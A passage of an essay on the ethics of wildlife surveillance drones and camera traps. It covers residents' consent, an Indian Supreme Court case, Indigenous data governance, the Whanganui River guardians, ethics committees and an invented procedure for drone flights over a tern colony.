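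Consulting only leaders can be worse than consulting nobody. At Corbett, Simlai found that the drone operators all came from privileged castes. Mongabay India reports that they asked the headman's permission before flying over mostly privileged villages, and took his advice on where to fly and whether any "suspicious" people had arrived. They turned up unannounced in villages of marginalised people and sometimes told residents, falsely, that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to identity cards. The team had technically consulted local people, but the headmen's advice could direct the drones at people it had not consulted.

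Consultation also fails when a refusal changes nothing. Norway's Supreme Court once cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support a decision the parliament had not consented to. The Expert Mechanism fears that such rulings will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. Staying away is sensible if officials can count attendance as support and ignore a refusal.

Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan carnivore ecologist, thinks consent to camera traps is a sham. He told Mongabay that nobody would agree to strangers putting a camera around their home, and that researchers should not use camera traps on community land at all. This seems too sweeping. Staff of the Snow Leopard Trust, a conservation charity, met residents who feared that cameras in the mountains could see into their houses, but who became comfortable with them after the staff showed them the pictures.

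The Trust's later experience strengthens Ogada's objection. In Kyrgyzstan its cameras photographed armed men where hunting was banned. The law required the researchers to give the pictures to the authorities, and the community lost its sizeable annual conservation bonus. Koustubh Sharma, the Trust's science director, wondered afterwards whether his team had explained the consequences clearly enough. Even if residents know what a camera can photograph, they have not given informed consent unless they also understand how the pictures could harm them.

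### The Indian Supreme Court case

Simlai petitioned India's highest court to order the national and state governments to set up an expert committee, which would write guidelines for surveillance technology in forest reserves. According to Shrivastava (2026), in *Wildlife Surveillance & Tribal Privacy*, the petition alleged that cameras had photographed women of the Van Gujjar community without notice or consent, and that official guidance on monitoring wildlife contained no safeguards for pictures of people.

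The court disposed of the case on 20 March 2026 without ruling on whether anyone's privacy had been violated. Its order, *Trishant Tapankumar Simlai versus State of Uttrakhand & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), leaves Simlai free to send his suggestions to the environment ministry. The judges wrote that it was "undisputed" that he had not yet approached the authorities. But Shrivastava reports that one of Simlai's lawyers told the judges that Simlai had done so and received no reply. One judge said cameras were essential because forest guards could not protect wildlife alone.

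The same court had been more willing to appoint experts on ecological questions. In 2024 it set up a committee to examine Corbett in depth, and in November 2025 it ruled on restoring the reserve, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *In re* (2025). The two cases had different histories, so the contrast doesn't prove that the judges care more about the forest than about the women in it. Residents still lack the national rules that Simlai sought, and the next step is up to a ministry whose guidance he criticised.

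### Control over data

*Indigenous data governance* is the right of Indigenous peoples to decide what data others collect about them, how and why, and who may use it. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, defines Indigenous data to include information about a people's environment and resources. A photograph of an empty path on their land or a map of predicted poaching could therefore count. The best-known standard is the CARE principles of 2019, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

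Software can put some of this into practice. Inuit developers built SIKU, an app whose users share environmental observations but keep ownership and control of their data. Under a similar arrangement, a village could lend a park the photos from its cameras for a tiger count and take them back if the police asked for them. A court order could still override the village, as the law did in Kyrgyzstan.

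Institutions that already hold data have been slow to give up control of it. Māori experts designed a data governance model for New Zealand's public service, but the government has made limited use of it and outside bodies still control much Māori data. The Expert Mechanism also describes private conservation projects that record Indigenous territories, turn the information into digital tokens and trade them, with no protection for the people's rights. In July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told a UN meeting in Geneva that others were already compiling community data without consent (*EMRIP19*, 2026).

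### Designing and running the system with residents

Residents have the most influence when they help choose the system's purpose. In Guyana, researchers worked with Indigenous communities to build drones and map farm plots on their traditional lands. Sandbrook and colleagues credit this involvement with letting the communities use the technology for their own needs. But everyone there wanted the map, and a patrol planner is a harder case because some of the people it affects would prefer it not to exist.

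Conservation technologists now endorse this approach in principle. Madhavapeddy (2025), in *Technology needs to unite conservation, not divide it*, quotes a letter in which the horizon-scan team urges developers to adopt participatory design and respect local knowledge. But the team asks developers to identify "conservation actors to guide the process", which could leave out a herder who has no interest in conservation.

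Some communities do the monitoring themselves, and the objective includes their interests because they wrote it. Indigenous groups in the Philippines piloted a community-based information system in 1994, and others now use it in 13 countries to track their land, traditional knowledge and rights. *Grounding drones in political ecology* (Bersaglio and colleagues, 2023) reports that communities in Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve fly drones to defend their right to go on living there. Communities in the Amazon use drones to record illegal miners and loggers.

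Local control does not protect everyone, though. Many men around Corbett told Simlai they approved of the cameras because women now spent less time in the forest and came home sooner. If the village council ran the cameras and men ran the council, the women might be worse off than under the forest department. A community system needs its own protection for people with little power, such as a right for the women to veto cameras on the paths they use.

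### The two guardians of the Whanganui River

None of these remedies helps a party that cannot answer. New Zealand tried a different one in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The Crown nominates one, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* explains that the two speak for the river, protect its health and act as landowner on its behalf. They must act in its interests and "for no other purpose".

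The selection was only partly open. When the first two guardians took office, an iwi representative told the Whanganui Chronicle that iwi had held a series of meetings about the names and that the Crown's side had made recommendations to a minister, but that she couldn't discuss other parts of the process. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reports that one of the first guardians later stepped down, and that the minister and the iwi body named her successor for a three-year term. Fixed terms give both sides a regular chance to replace a guardian, but they also give a guardian who wants another term a reason not to upset either side.

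The law binds the guardians to Tupua te Kawa, a set of values that treats the river as a living whole. This approach suits a river better than a herd, because a guardian of the whole could reasonably approve a cull of introduced fish, or a drone that frightens a few ducks to save the wetland. An animal that suffers for the good of its ecosystem would need a separate representative.

### Ethics committees and citizen panels

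Animal ethics committees come closer to that role. In many countries, researchers must submit animal experiments to a committee for review. An Australian committee includes a vet, a scientist, someone with a record of commitment to animal welfare, and a lay member from outside animal research. The members ask whether the study is needed, whether fewer animals would do, and how to reduce the harm. They can demand changes, refuse approval or stop a study.

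Animal ethics committees review only research, so a park that flies drones on routine patrols may not need anyone's approval. The US Animal Welfare Act rules also exempt field studies of wild animals from committee approval unless they are invasive, harm the animals or materially alter their behaviour. Whether a drone study needs approval can therefore depend on the same reaction the researchers want to measure. The institution that wants the research usually also appoints the committee, which leaves the committee poorly placed to refuse.

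A citizen panel could decide trade-offs that a committee of specialists should not, such as how to weigh frightening gulls against photographing residents. Randomly chosen residents would hear the evidence and set the range of weights, and a few of them would be assigned to argue for the animals. In conservation this is mainly a proposal. Its obvious risks are that advocates will argue better for elephants than for terns, and that they can claim almost anything about the animals because the animals cannot contradict them.

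Rules about evidence would reduce that danger. They could require an advocate for a herd to rely on measured reactions in the same species, or say plainly if there are none, and to disclose findings that hurt their case, such as signs that the animals are calm. The park should not choose the advocates by itself. A welfare charity could nominate one and a university another. Only an outside body should be able to remove them, for misconduct or neglect but not for objecting too often.

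### A procedure for one drone programme

Suppose a park wants to fly a drone over a lake where common terns nest. It hopes to count the birds and catch people setting illegal nets. Women from a nearby village cut reeds on the shore. (The case is invented.)

Before the park chooses a route, it lists everyone the possible flights might affect. The list includes the terns, other birds on the lake, the reed cutters, lawful fishers and suspected poachers. An outside organisation then interviews the women who cut reeds, without the headman present. They accept the bird count but refuse the patrol flights, and they ask for no flights on the two days a week when they work. The park drops the patrols.

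One advocate speaks for the tern population and another for the individual birds. They agree on a hard constraint that the drone stay at least 170 metres from the colony, close to the distance Velilla and colleagues recommend for common terns. A flight ends if more than a tenth of the colony takes off. The programme stops if that happens on two flights out of any ten, or if anyone passes on a picture of a person. The drone's objective, written only after these limits are set, is to count as many nests as possible within them.

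The colony takes off on the fourth and ninth flights, so the programme stops under a rule fixed in advance. Without that rule, the park could have called the two disturbances bad luck and kept flying. The population advocate wants to carry on, because an accurate count could help win protection for the lake. The advocate for individual birds wants to fly at 250 metres with a longer lens. They try 250 metres, and the count is slightly less accurate.

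| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List the affected parties | Impact assessments do this for people; listing animals for each possible route is a proposal |
| Consult those who can answer | Tried, but seldom with a real right to refuse |
| Appoint advocates for the rest | Tried for a river; a proposal for drones |
| Set limits and stopping rules | Field crews use them for animals; for harm to people they are mostly a proposal |
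| Monitor harm | Crews have posted observers to watch animals; few projects track effects on residents |
| Allow cancellation | Parks do cancel programmes; letting residents or advocates do so is a proposal |

Kruger National Park, for example, dropped its anti-poaching drones after a one-year trial, according to Mongabay India. Cancellation is therefore practical, at least when the park itself wants it, but the procedure as a whole remains untested.

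### Cost, delay and species near extinction

Parks that can't afford enough rangers will object to paying for interviews and advocates, but they can use a simpler procedure where monitoring is less intrusive. For a bird count far from any house, a notice with a telephone number may be enough, while a park that puts cameras on a firewood path should follow every step. Sandbrook and colleagues suggest that engaging residents also reduces vandalism, but the earlier camera-trap survey found as much interference where teams had told residents about the cameras as where they hadn't. A park should consult residents because they have a right to be heard and know things it doesn't, rather than to save money. Consultation also burdens residents. The Expert Mechanism notes that many Inuit in Greenland are tired of constant research that brings their communities no noticeable benefit.

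Delay matters when animals breed once a year, because a park that misses the season must wait a year for the next. The park can usually avoid missing it by starting talks the season before and by flying first over areas where nobody lives. Some delay is unavoidable, because people need time to reach a decision in their own way.

The objection is most serious when a species may disappear. If somebody is poisoning a region's last 40 vultures, all of them could die during three months of meetings, and nobody can reverse an extinction. Sandbrook and colleagues accept that a genuine crisis may justify more surveillance, but warn that declaring one is a political act, which the science doesn't always support. Somebody other than the park should therefore confirm the emergency, and the extra powers should expire. The park might fly over poisoned carcasses for 30 days while the talks begin, deleting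 pictures of people the same day and training no model on them. The bans on beatings and unlawful raids would still apply.

Residents might still refuse when the 30 days are up. On Indigenous land, the Canadian test offers a way to decide whether the government may proceed anyway. The government would have to show that it had consulted the people properly, that its aim was compelling to them as well as to the wider public, that the measure was necessary and proportionate, and that it would not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. A few more weeks of flights over carcasses might pass, but a permanent camera on every path probably would not.
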